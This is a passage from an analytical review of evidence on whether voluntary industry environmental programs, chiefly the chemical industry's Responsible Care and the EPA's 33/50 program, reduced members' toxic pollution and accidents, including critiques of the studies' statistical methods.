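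Members did improve over the period. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's sample, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by an average of 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. These figures are not evidence that the program worked, because they don't adjust for differences between the two groups, and members started out dirtier. They do show that "slower improvement" means slower than one would expect of similar firms outside the program.

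The industry's progress is not evidence for the program either. According to the EPA, releases from US manufacturing as a whole fell by 42.8% between 1988 and 1997. That figure is in pounds and is not adjusted for toxicity, so it is not strictly comparable, but it suggests that other industries also made large cuts.

### Free-riding and other explanations

The evidence that members did not improve faster is much stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly. The estimated effect of membership on improvement was negative in all eight versions of the two comparisons, although two of these results could easily be due to chance. The eight estimates are not independent, because they come from the same data and may share the same errors. Still, if workshops and embarrassment in front of other chief executives had greatly reduced members' toxic emissions, at least one estimate would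 probably have been positive. The main exception would be if the program had helped non-members just as much.

The evidence of moral hazard is weaker, because members' emissions fell at least as fast after 1990 as before. King and Lenox found that members' reductions did not speed up as much as non-members' did. This is evidence of moral hazard only if members' reductions would have sped up as much as non-members' without the program. That is plausible, because both groups faced the same public reporting rules. But members were mostly large companies, and some may already have made the cheapest cuts.

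King and Lenox could not observe firms' effort directly. They did not know which management practices each firm had adopted, how much it spent, or whether inspectors and neighbours treated it more leniently after it joined the program. Free-riding would explain their results, but so would faithful compliance with a pollution-prevention code that set no amount or deadline for reductions.

King and Lenox found that dirty firms generally improved faster than clean ones. The free-riding account predicts that this difference would be smaller among members, but King and Lenox did not report whether it was. Knowing this would have helped to distinguish firms that joined for protection from firms that joined to learn.

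Toxic emissions are also only one of the things the codes covered. King and Lenox chose them because the public worried about them and plants had to report them every year. Serious accidents are too rare to show much about a single firm. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have done better on worker safety, transport or emergency planning. Members may equally have done worse, because companies can more easily neglect work that outsiders cannot compare across firms.

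King and Lenox blamed the disappointing results on the lack of penalties and proposed that "informed outsiders" should enforce programs of this kind. Their theory gives good reasons to think penalties would help, but they could not test this with their data. Every member of Responsible Care faced the same weak enforcement, so comparing them with non-members cannot show whether they would have done better under stricter enforcement.

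## Later studies of members' pollution and accidents

King and Lenox could only partly correct for self-selection, so their results may have understated or overstated how well Responsible Care worked. A company with old plants may join because it can't work out how to clean them up, while another may join just as it orders scrubbers it would have bought anyway.

### How a firm's other plants can help

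Adjusting for size, industry and past emissions accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. To deal with hidden differences, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not directly affect a plant's pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on companies joining Responsible Care with all their plants or none. They give the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators or local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow already has to do some of what membership would involve, so joining costs it less. This makes all of Dow's plants more likely to join, including one in Louisiana. But pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants with "sister" plants under pressure elsewhere pollute more than similar plants without them, membership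 is the likely reason.

Some invented numbers show how this produces an estimate. Suppose that 60% of the Louisiana plants with sister plants under pressure belong to the program, compared with 40% of the others, and that the first group pollutes 2% more on average. If the pressure elsewhere matters only through membership, 20 extra percentage points of membership caused the whole 2%. The effect of membership on a single plant is then

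difference in pollution ÷ difference in membership = 2% ÷ 0.20 = 10%

The real calculation adjusts for many other factors and uses several instruments at once. For firms with more than one plant, the instruments include how dirty the other plants' sub-industries were, who lived near those plants, and how much of their pollution fell under federal technology standards for hazardous air pollutants.

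About a third of the observations came from single-plant firms, which needed different instruments. One was whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. In an earlier draft of the study, an otherwise typical plant had a 40% chance of being in the program if its owner had belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989, and a 7% chance if not. Another was the share of other plants in the same sub-industry that belonged to the program.

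### What the pollution study found

The published version (2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase equals three to four years of normal progress. Pollution per employee rose by almost as much, 15.1%, so the result does not depend on using the number of workers as a stand-in for output.

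The earlier draft used a smaller sample (2,735 plants of 1,523 firms) and measured toxic air pollution per employee. It also found no average reduction, but the increases it found were smaller and less certain.

| Comparison in the draft | Members relative to similar non-members | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for self-selection | 24% higher | Yes |
| With instruments, all plants | 5% higher | No |
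| With instruments, firms with several plants | 3% higher | No |
| With instruments, each plant compared with itself over time | 11% higher | No |
| With instruments, 1990–1995 only | 7% higher | Only at the 10% level |
| With instruments, 1990–1992 or 1999–2001 only | 9% higher | Only at the 10% level |

A result significant only at the 10% level is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce one at least as strong up to 10% of the time.

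Members looked 24% dirtier than similar plants before the correction for self-selection, and 3% to 5% dirtier after it. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the kind of firm that belonged to the program rather than from the effects of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that firms that found pollution hard to cut joined to look green. This would be adverse selection, at least among firms that joined after the program began.

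The two versions differ on how much harm membership did. The draft's main estimate has a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, and both published figures are above that range. The same two researchers, studying the same program over almost the same years, got estimates that differed by a factor of three or more after they changed the sample and the method. The size of the increase is therefore quite uncertain. The failure to find a reduction is more reliable because it holds in both versions.

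### Why members' pollution could fall faster

During the 1990s, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year for members and 2.6% a year for non-members. These raw figures aren't enough to show that membership helped, because members' plants were on average about three times as polluting per employee as non-members' plants, and dirty plants usually improve faster.

Suppose there are only two types of plant, dirty and clean, and that members own mostly dirty ones. The figures in this table are invented.

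| | Yearly fall at dirty plants | Yearly fall at clean plants | Share of plants that are dirty | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12% | 0% | 90% | 10.8% |
| Non-members | 15% | 1% | 10% | 2.4% |

Pollution falls less at members' plants than at non-members' plants, among both dirty and clean plants. But members' average fall is more than four times as large, because nearly all their plants are of the type that improves quickly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared plants that had similar pollution the year before, which is roughly like comparing plants within a single column of this table.

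A few extremely dirty plants may also account for much of the raw difference. The standard deviation of toxic pollution per employee was about ten times the average. If a handful of the worst members installed new equipment, the members' average would drop sharply even if most of their plants hardly changed. The statistical models use percentage changes, so they give such plants much less weight.

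### How much depends on the instruments

The draft reports estimates from eight combinations of sample and instruments, all showing an increase of between 2% and 5%. This is only partly reassuring, because none of the combinations relied on sister plants alone. Each also included either the firm's early membership of the association or its membership in the previous year, and these predicted membership far better than anything about the firm's other plants.

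The evidence for the Dow example is mixed. In one version of the analysis, firms were more likely to join if more of their other plants' pollution came under federal technology standards, as the example suggests. But in another, firms were less likely to join if their other plants were in counties that broke federal air-quality limits, where one would expect local pressure to be strongest.

Membership in the previous year is a doubtful instrument. If a firm joined because its pollution was hard to cut, that problem probably still affects its emissions a year later. But dropping this instrument hardly changed the draft's estimates, and the published version no longer lists it.

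Early membership of the association is better but has a similar weakness. Long-standing members may have had older plants that were harder to improve, and the study's adjustments may not have accounted for this. The program would then look worse than it was because of the age of the plants.

The sister-plant instruments assume that work at one plant does not affect pollution at another. But Dow's engineers might use in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, so that pressure in New Jersey would lower pollution in Louisiana and the program would look better than it was. Or Dow might pay for the work in New Jersey by postponing repairs in Louisiana, or move dirty production there, which would make the program look worse than it was. Only the second possibility could help explain the finding that membership increased pollution.

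Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments produced conflicting estimates and found no sign that they did. As they point out, no test can prove that an instrument is valid. Several instruments could produce similar estimates because they share the same flaw.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used the same kind of instrument on data from 1995 to 2010. In their preliminary results, members' emissions were higher than non-members' throughout. This fits the earlier work, but it is weaker evidence than an estimate of membership's effect, because members had polluted more from the start.

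All these studies use the Toxics Release Inventory, which relies on firms' own reports. Instrumental variables can correct for which firms join, but not for changes in how firms report after joining. More careful measurement by members could therefore account for some of the apparent increase in their pollution.

### Which members improved

Free-riding would leave the dirtiest members with little reason to improve, whereas peer pressure and shared know-how should help them most. The draft's results favour the second prediction, since the estimated effect of membership was better for plants that had been dirtier the year before. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that advice or pressure from other members helped the dirtiest plants, while cleaner plants were more likely to benefit from the program's reputation without cutting their pollution. The shield effect would predict a different pattern,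 because clean plants attract few complaints and need little protection.

But very few plants seem to have improved because of the program. In the draft, the researchers found a statistically significant reduction in pollution for only about 1% of the yearly observations of members' plants, and a significant increase for roughly a third. They also estimated that if the 884 non-member plants in their 1999 data had joined, 377 would have become significantly more polluting and 17 significantly less.

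The draft also includes a test of Dawson and Segerson's idea that some firms will make the effort even if others free-ride. Membership had much the same effect on large firms and plants as on small ones.

### A different result for accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they combined the pollution data with federal records of accidents in which at least one worker died or three went to hospital. They found 304 such accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. The published version (2013) gives the same figures, 2.99 accidents and 69.3%.

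The result is significant only at the 10% level and does not appear in the raw data, where members had more accidents than non-members. The next table shows accidents per 100 plants per year. Its last column covers accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions, high pressure, or violations of workplace-safety rules related to the program's codes.

| | All accidents | Accidents related to the codes |
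|---|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, as estimated by the model | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members, as the model estimates they would have done without the program | 4.31 | 6.70 |

The whole benefit comes from the last row. Accepting it means accepting that, without the program, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. A higher rate is plausible because members owned bigger plants that handled more toxic chemicals, but this is a very large difference.

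The estimates in the last row are also inconsistent. Accidents related to the codes are a subset of all accidents, so there can't be 6.70 of them among a total of 4.31. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated the two columns separately, and the inconsistency suggests that at least one of the estimates is far off.

The published version also matches each member plant with non-member plants that looked equally likely to join. This simpler method gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. If members would otherwise have had 0.66 more accidents per 100 plants a year, the program prevented about 29% of their accidents, compared with 69% under the main estimate. Matching can't account for hidden differences between firms, but it suggests that members' raw accident rate was higher because of the kind of plants they owned. I think 0.66 is the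 more believable figure.

The main estimate depends on a single instrument, the share of a firm's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules forced companies to control these pollutants anyway, so a firm with a high share gave up little by signing the pollution-prevention code and could benefit from the publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because an incinerator that burns off fumes does not prevent falls or a build-up of pressure. That is reasonable, but a high share might also indicate that the firm's plants handle volatile chemicals, which could make accidents more likely whether or not the firm joins.

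### Attempts to repeat the accident result

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. Members' raw accident rate was again higher, at 0.81 per 100 plants a year compared with 0.64 for non-members. The researchers suggest that the program may have worked only in its early years, or that non-members may have caught up.

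Non-members had reason to catch up with members because legal requirements were increasing for both. A federal standard for preventing chemical accidents took effect in 1992. According to Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

A second analysis, in an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), makes the early-success explanation less convincing. It used a smaller sample and split the period in two. For 1995 to 2004, the estimate pointed towards more accidents but was not significant. For 2005 to 2010, it showed a reduction that was significant only at the 10% level. If the program had worked mainly at the start, one would expect the reduction in the earlier period instead, although neither period includes the program's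 first few years.

The instrument's relationship with membership also differed. In the original study, firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. In the 2017 appendix, they were less likely to join between 1995 and 2004, and the share had almost no bearing on membership after that. Li and colleagues had predicted a negative relationship, reasoning that firms already paying for mandatory controls would not want the extra cost of a voluntary program. There are plausible explanations for both a positive and a negative relationship, which is a reason not to put much trust in either explanation. When an instrument barely predicts membership, the estimate depends mostly on the model's assumptions about hidden differences between firms, so the reduction after 2005 is weak evidence too.

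These studies do not refute the original result. They cover different years, and Li and colleagues left out plants that moved between member and non-member owners or stopped reporting their emissions. Accidents this serious are also rare. The 2014 sample contains only 150, including 55 at members' plants, so a few more or fewer could change the result. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise or as large as 69%.

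### Why accidents and pollution might differ

If the program did reduce accidents but not pollution, one reason may be that accidents cost the firm more, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance and legal bills. Pollution mostly harms other people. Lenox gives the example of a factory that pollutes a river and does not pay for the damage to fisheries downstream. Many of the chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory were not regulated, so a company often gained little by releasing less of them.

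Accidents and pollution also require different fixes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention and reorganising the work, and that workers will cooperate because their own safety is at stake. Cutting pollution often means buying treatment equipment or redesigning the production process.

The condition introduced earlier, b + s + pF ≥ c, can be used to check this argument. In that example, a firm inside the program had a reputational gain of 2 and faced outside pressure of 4 and no penalty, so it would not do work that cost 10. Suppose that accident prevention also costs 10 but saves the firm an average of 7 a year in damage, insurance and legal bills. The net cost is 3, which is less than 2 + 4 = 6, so the firm does the work even though membership shields it. Pollution control brings no such saving, so the firm still neglects it.

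This explains why members might look after safety while neglecting pollution, but not why they would have fewer accidents than comparable non-members. A non-member faces outside pressure of 9, so it has even more reason to spend a net 3 on safety. If every firm already acted in its own interest, the program would add nothing.

The argument therefore also depends on some firms overlooking precautions that would pay for themselves. This happened at BP's Texas City refinery. Federal investigators blamed the 2005 explosion there on cost-cutting and a failure to invest by senior executives, and the disaster was enormously expensive for BP. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think that the program's annual reports, peer pressure and self-audits drew managers' attention to dangers they had neglected. On this view, a program without penalties can help firms notice precautions that are already in their interest,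 but it can't make them do expensive work that mainly benefits others.

The details of the accident study do little to confirm this explanation. The estimated reduction was larger for accidents related to the codes, but any explanation in which the program worked would predict that, and the estimate for those accidents is the least believable. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents, which are among the costliest for a firm, but there were only about a hundred of them. The costs of accidents also aren't purely private, since Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accident hurts other chemical companies.

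The split may have other causes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that managers may have given priority to accident prevention because the program was a response to Bhopal. Deaths are also harder to overlook than leaks, which a company can miss when it estimates its emissions. Members that check carefully for leaks might therefore appear to pollute more than they would have outside the program, without appearing to have more accidents. The accident result is also fragile, so the split may be smaller than the two published papers suggest.

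### Evidence from other countries

These comparisons all use American data, although chemical associations in about 60 countries run the program. According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Chemistry industry reduces emissions footprint by 87 per cent*, members cut their emissions by 87% after 1992. But the announcement compares members only with their own past, so stricter laws, plant closures and new technology could account for much of the fall. Comparing members with non-members would be difficult in Canada, because by 1994 the association's members held more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, which left few similar firms outside the program. Gunningham's work on Australia concentrated on weaknesses in the program's design, which help explain the American results but do not show whether Australian members polluted less.

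## Results of other voluntary environmental programs

Responsible Care was run by a trade association that depended on its members' dues, and its pollution code didn't specify how much to cut pollution or by when. Other voluntary programs have had government sponsors, numerical goals or outside auditors. If those programs clearly reduced pollution, Responsible Care's design was probably at fault. Otherwise, the problem may extend to voluntary programs more generally.

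### The 33/50 program

The EPA aimed to cut national releases of its 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. In 1991 it wrote to the chief executives of the 600 companies with the largest releases, and later to several thousand more. Vidovic and Khanna report in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011) that about 1,300 companies joined, and that these had produced over 60% of the 1988 releases. Companies did not have to set numerical targets and could drop out without a penalty. The EPA named participants in its reports and sent them a certificate of appreciation when they joined.

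In the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program, a company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008, early draft) identified 1,268 participating companies with more than 5,800 plants. Only 1,033 of those plants had made a commitment. The others could benefit from their company's reputation without doing anything, which is free-riding within a single firm.

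According to the EPA, releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But companies had other reasons to cut them. The Toxics Release Inventory had recently begun to publicise every plant's figures, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act listed all 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, so companies could expect compulsory controls later. Two of the chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to phase them out by 1996. These two made up about 14% of the 1988 total and fell by 86%, while the other 15 fell by 40%, so the two accounted for about a quarter of the total reduction.

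The 1988 baseline also gave companies credit for cuts they had made before the EPA invited anyone. In Bi and Khanna's data, releases fell by 57.6% between 1988 and 1995, and about half of that fall had happened by 1991, the program's first year. (The EPA's own figures put more of it after 1991.)

Studies disagree about whether participants in the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program cut their releases by more than they would have otherwise. Khanna and Damon (1999) found a statistically significant reduction at chemical firms between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam (2008) also credited the program with lower pollution, as did Bi and Khanna (2012) in a study covering 1988 to 1995. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found reductions in some industries but not in others. Vidovic and Khanna found no effect in their studies of firms (2007) and plants (2011).

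### Why the 33/50 studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of companies. The next table shows how much releases of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995, before any statistical adjustment. All the figures are from Vidovic and Khanna.

| Group | Fall among participants | Fall among non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| All firms in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly owned firms in their main sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
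| Plants in their larger sample, whoever owned them | 50.9% | 38.6% |
| Plants owned by publicly owned participating firms | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Participants seem to have done much better in the full records, but not when only publicly owned firms are counted. Researchers often study publicly owned firms because they have to publish financial data, and that choice alone could make the program look useless.

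Researchers also differ in how they treat earlier cuts. Suppose a company decided in 1989 to replace a toxic solvent, joined 33/50 during the work, and finished in 1993. Researchers who ignore that earlier decision will wrongly credit the program with the change. According to Bi and Khanna, the 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna covered more industries than Khanna and Damon had, and the apparent benefit disappeared once Vidovic and Khanna accounted for earlier cuts and the overall yearly trend. Gamper-Rabindran avoided another source of false credit by excluding the two ozone-depleting chemicals.

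Most studies counted every plant of a participating company as a participant, although fewer than one in five of those plants had made a commitment. In a draft paper, Bi and Khanna counted only the plants that had, and estimated that participation lowered a plant's releases by about 30% a year relative to similar plants. When they counted every plant of a participating company, the estimate fell to about 6%. The published version reports the same pattern. Counting plants that made no commitment could explain why some company-level studies found no effect, but not why Khanna and Damon, who also used company-level data, found a reduction.

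The estimate of 30% a year is hard to believe. It implies that after four years, a participating plant would release only about a quarter as much as an identical plant outside the program (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). In the third row of the table above, participants' releases fell to 49.1% of their 1991 level and non-participants' to 61.4%, so participants ended up only about 20% lower. The two calculations need not match exactly, because the biggest polluters dominate the raw totals while the statistical model gives every plant equal weight. But both can be right only if participating plants would otherwise have done far worse than the rest.

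Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also used the commitments of individual plants, but only at 197 publicly owned companies that had joined. They compared the 126 plants that had made a commitment with the companies' other 1,908 plants. Since a company got the same publicity whichever of its plants took part, they reasoned that this would show what a plant's pledge achieves without any reward. But a chief executive who joined may have told every plant to cut back, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

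Their results are also less negative than their conclusion that participation was not associated with lower releases. Their first estimate is that participation lowered a plant's releases by 43%, with a margin of error from a 75% reduction to a 29% increase. A second version gave a similar figure, and a third gave a larger, statistically significant reduction. With only 126 participating plants, the study could easily have missed a quite large effect.

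Vidovic and Khanna repeated the analysis on a larger sample of 8,583 plants, including those of companies that had never joined, and found no significant effect. When they used Bi and Khanna's method, they estimated an increase in releases that was significant only at the 10% level. Both teams used the Toxics Release Inventory and got their lists of participating plants from the same research company.

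The two studies used different instrumental variables for whether a plant joined. Vidovic and Khanna assumed that a plant's cuts in releases between 1988 and 1990 affected whether it joined but had no direct effect on its later releases. Bi and Khanna tested that assumption on their own data and rejected it. The assumption seems doubtful, since a plant that has just made its easiest cuts will find the next ones harder. Bi and Khanna relied partly on whether the EPA had invited the parent company in the first two rounds. This instrument also has a weakness, because the EPA chose the first 600 companies for their large releases, and large polluters may have had more room to improve.

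Bi and Khanna's draft also found that the reductions came from plants that joined in 1991. Plants that joined later did no better than non-participants, perhaps because they could benefit from the good reputation the program already had. But companies that had started cutting before 1991 had a reason to sign up early, so early joiners may already have been further along with their reductions.

In later work, *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* found that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source, which was what the EPA had most wanted. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, which covers about 12,000 plants, found that participants no longer adopted more of these practices than other plants after the program ended. They still adopted more recycling, recovery and treatment, with a shift towards treatment.

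The program probably led some early participants to cut their releases, but nobody has established by how much. Its record is still better than Responsible Care's in the 1990s, when no study comparing members' plants with similar nonmember plants found that membership had reduced pollution overall.

### Electric utilities and ski resorts

Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electric utilities to limit greenhouse gas emissions in the second half of the 1990s. Utilities chose their own pledges and faced no penalty for missing them. Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000) found that joining did not lead to larger cuts in carbon dioxide. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) also found no overall difference between participants and other utilities, but found that early joiners cut their emissions more than late joiners.

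This resembles the pattern in Bi and Khanna's draft. In both programs, companies that joined late may have cared more about the label than about reducing pollution. But early joiners in Climate Challenge also faced more political pressure from their states, which could have made them cut emissions even without the program.

Utilities' own reports would be a poor way to judge their progress. Vidovic and Khanna cite research that found companies disclosed their results selectively in the Department of Energy's voluntary register of greenhouse-gas reductions, and may not have made the reductions they reported. The compulsory reports to the Toxics Release Inventory also contain errors, but a company cannot legally leave out a year of high releases.

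The US ski industry's trade association launched Sustainable Slopes in 2000. Like Responsible Care, it asked members to follow broad principles and assess themselves. It had no outside audits and no penalties for poor performance. Rivera and de Leon (2004) compared ski areas in the western United States using grades from a coalition of environmental groups, and found that participants had lower grades than non-participants. Their 2006 follow-up with Koerber found that, five years into the program, participants performed no better overall than non-participants, although they scored higher on conserving natural resources.

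Those grades do not measure how much a resort pollutes. Campaigners tend to object to new runs, so a growing resort could get a poor grade even if it used less energy and water per visitor. The first study also compared participants and non-participants soon after the program began, when low grades would reflect who had joined more than what the program had done. The follow-up is better evidence that the program achieved little, because participants had had time to improve.

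### ISO 14001

An ISO 14001 auditor checks a firm's management system, not its emissions, and the firm doesn't have to publish the findings. A firm could therefore run a well-documented system and still pollute heavily.

The earliest studies found large benefits, but Vidovic and colleagues explain why these results are unreliable. One study surveyed only certified firms, so it could not compare them with uncertified ones. Others relied on questionnaires in which managers judged the benefits of a certificate they had probably chosen to get.

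Better studies compared certified and uncertified plants over time. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 US plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for each plant's history and for self-selection. Toffel (2006) reached the same conclusion with a different method of choosing comparable plants. Vidovic and colleagues consider these the two most systematic studies of the standard. They also cite Russo (2009), who found that emissions were lower at plants that had adopted the standard early, and fell further the longer a plant stayed certified.

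A less favourable study by King and two co-authors in 2005 found that outsiders could take certification as a sign that a firm was working on its management system, but that certification was not associated with lower emissions.

Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that some followed the standard largely for show, and their procedures had little to do with employees' daily work. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but if it is common, the average benefit that Potoski and Prakash found must come from the certified plants that took the standard seriously.

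Self-selection remains the main reason to doubt that certification itself reduces emissions. Certification costs money, and a plant with good records and few problems can pass an audit more easily than a badly run one. The better studies adjust for past emissions, but that doesn't account for a new manager who may both apply for the certificate and fix the leaks.

### Effects on plants that never joined

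All these comparisons use non-participants to estimate what participants would have done without the program. Evidence from Ohio suggests that this can be wrong. Under the Tox-Minus Initiative, officials there invited plants to reduce their toxic emissions voluntarily. Wolverton, Griffiths and Wheeler (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that an invitation led to a significant fall in a plant's air emissions whether or not the plant joined, but participants made larger cuts in the emissions that the Clean Air Act regulates.

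The EPA's letters inviting the 600 largest polluters to join the 33/50 program may have alerted them that officials had noticed their emissions. If so, some companies that declined to join would have cut their emissions too, and comparing them with participants would understate the program's effect.

Mexico's Clean Industry Program is a more extreme case. Plants that passed an environmental audit received a government certificate and could in effect put off inspections and fines. In a draft study, Foster and Gutierrez (2016) found that the plants most likely to apply were those that could comply cheaply, and that certification had little effect on their emissions. But the authorities seem to have treated the lack of a certificate as a warning sign. They carried out more inspections and targeted them better, and overall emissions fell. Foster and Gutierrez used remote-sensing estimates of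 local air quality, so their result does not depend on what companies reported.

A study that compared only certified and uncertified plants in Mexico would have missed most of this benefit, or even counted it against the program. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have helped non-members in a similar way, through campaigners and neighbours rather than inspectors. The Mexican result makes this more plausible. But Mexican plants had to pass an audit before officials could learn anything from the certificate, whereas chemical companies only had to belong to the association to take part in Responsible Care.

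### Expulsion and the choice to join

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs to see whether the threat of expulsion affects which firms join, using data on over 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not.

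Nash describes how differently the four associations treated their members. The chemical distributors' association suspended several companies that missed its first self-assessment deadline in 1992, and in 1995 it expelled three that refused to send their written policies to an outside reviewer. The forestry association also expelled members, but Responsible Care had expelled none. The textile association relied on peer pressure, and its code was optional even for members. About a third of them adopted it, mostly suppliers of clothing brands with their own codes, such as Levi's and The Gap.

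A firm that plans to ignore the rules has less reason to join if it expects the association to expel it and would lose more from expulsion than it gained from membership. Chemical distributors probably had that much to lose, since their suppliers could take their business elsewhere, but chemical manufacturers whose customers didn't care about Responsible Care probably had less.

The comparison cannot show that expulsion caused the difference. An association whose members are mostly clean can more easily be strict, because few of them will leave. Customers may also have kept dirty firms out of some programs, regardless of the rules. Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation. In the known cases, the distributors' association expelled members for refusing a check, not for polluting, and it kept their names secret. At most, the evidence suggests that firms with something to hide avoid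 programs that check their members. It does not show whether members improve after they join.

### The pattern across programs

In 2008 Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. They counted only measured changes, such as those in pollution, recycling or time spent out of compliance with the law. *Study* (2008), an account of their work in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, describes the results as disappointing. Darnall said that some companies took credit for membership without really following the program's goals. Others met the goals, but the goals were so weak that companies outside the program might be aiming higher. Both problems could apply to Responsible Care.

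The review predates much of the work on 33/50 and Responsible Care, including Bi and Khanna's favourable results. If most of the studies it pooled failed to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't, their average will have the same bias.

The next table sets Responsible Care beside the other programs for which there are results on environmental performance.

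| Program | Checks | Penalties | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Members graded themselves | No expulsions | No overall fall in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
| 33/50 | Public record of emissions | None | Disputed; probably some cuts by early joiners |
| Climate Challenge | Utilities reported their own progress | None | None overall; early joiners did better than late ones |
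| Sustainable Slopes | Members assessed themselves | None | No better overall |
| ISO 14001 | Outside audit | Loss of certificate | Larger cuts in most of the better studies |
| Clean Industry (Mexico) | Audit before certification | No certificate | Little, but overall pollution fell |

Responsible Care looks fairly typical of programs whose members report on themselves. None of the three such programs in the table clearly reduced its members' pollution. ISO 14001, which uses outside auditors, has the best results. 33/50 may have done better than the self-reported programs because anyone could look up a plant's emissions. This fits the view that members do more when outsiders can check their performance.

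But six programs are too few to establish that audits improve results, and they differ in many other ways. ISO 14001 attracts firms whose customers demand a certificate, 33/50 covered chemicals that were about to face new laws, and ski resorts have little in common with chemical plants. Mexico's program required an audit and still had little effect on the plants that passed. Even if audits made no difference, there would be a one-in-three chance that the program with the best results was one of the two that used them.

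The table provides even less evidence about penalties, because no program in it fined its members. The worst a firm could expect was to lose a certificate or fail to get one. Researchers also did not choose these programs at random. The United States alone has more than 200 regional and national programs, according to Environmental Protection, but researchers have mostly studied those whose members already had to report their emissions to the government. Programs without such data may perform worse, because their members are harder to check.

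## Whether membership protects firms from scrutiny

Membership of a voluntary program may shield a firm from pressure by neighbours, inspectors or investors. This does harm only if outsiders give members credit for belonging and therefore put less pressure on them, and poor performers then do less than they otherwise would. King and Lenox found slower improvement among members. Shielding could explain this, but so could older plants, which is why each step needs its own evidence.

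### Whether outsiders notice membership

The EPA offered recognition to firms that joined the 33/50 program, but according to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, there is little evidence that they got much from the broader public, and even a researcher had to make an effort to find out who had joined. Firms that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than other firms, as one would expect if shoppers didn't know about the program.

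Responsible Care had a large advertising budget and was probably better known. Even so, LaPlante cites a survey by an international federation of chemical workers' unions in which 35% of the union employees contacted had never heard of the program. Most of the unions that had heard of it were sceptical.

People who dealt directly with a plant may have been more impressed. Barnett and King quote a city manager who had fewer fears about an Exxon chemical plant after touring it and learning how much testing and monitoring the company did. But the manager credited Exxon for its openness and for what it had shown, and a company with leaking tanks could not earn the same trust just by signing the same principles.

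Regulators are more likely than the public to know which firms belong to a program, and they can do more for a firm they trust.

### Inspections of firms in the 33/50 program

The EPA described 33/50 as "enforcement neutral", meaning firms would get no extra scrutiny for staying out and no relief for joining. Innes and Sam tested this using records of Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions from 1989 to 1995 at 1,257 plants owned by 319 manufacturing firms. Enforcement actions ranged from notices of violation to lawsuits and criminal charges.

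About half of the firms in the sample joined, and those that had recently faced an enforcement action were more likely to do so. In 1989 and 1990, 42% of the firms that later joined faced an enforcement action, compared with 10% of the others. Some of this gap is explained by size, because participants were much larger. After adjusting for size, pollution and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that an earlier enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by 12 percentage points.

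The next table shows the share of plants that had at least one inspection or enforcement action in a typical year, before any adjustment.

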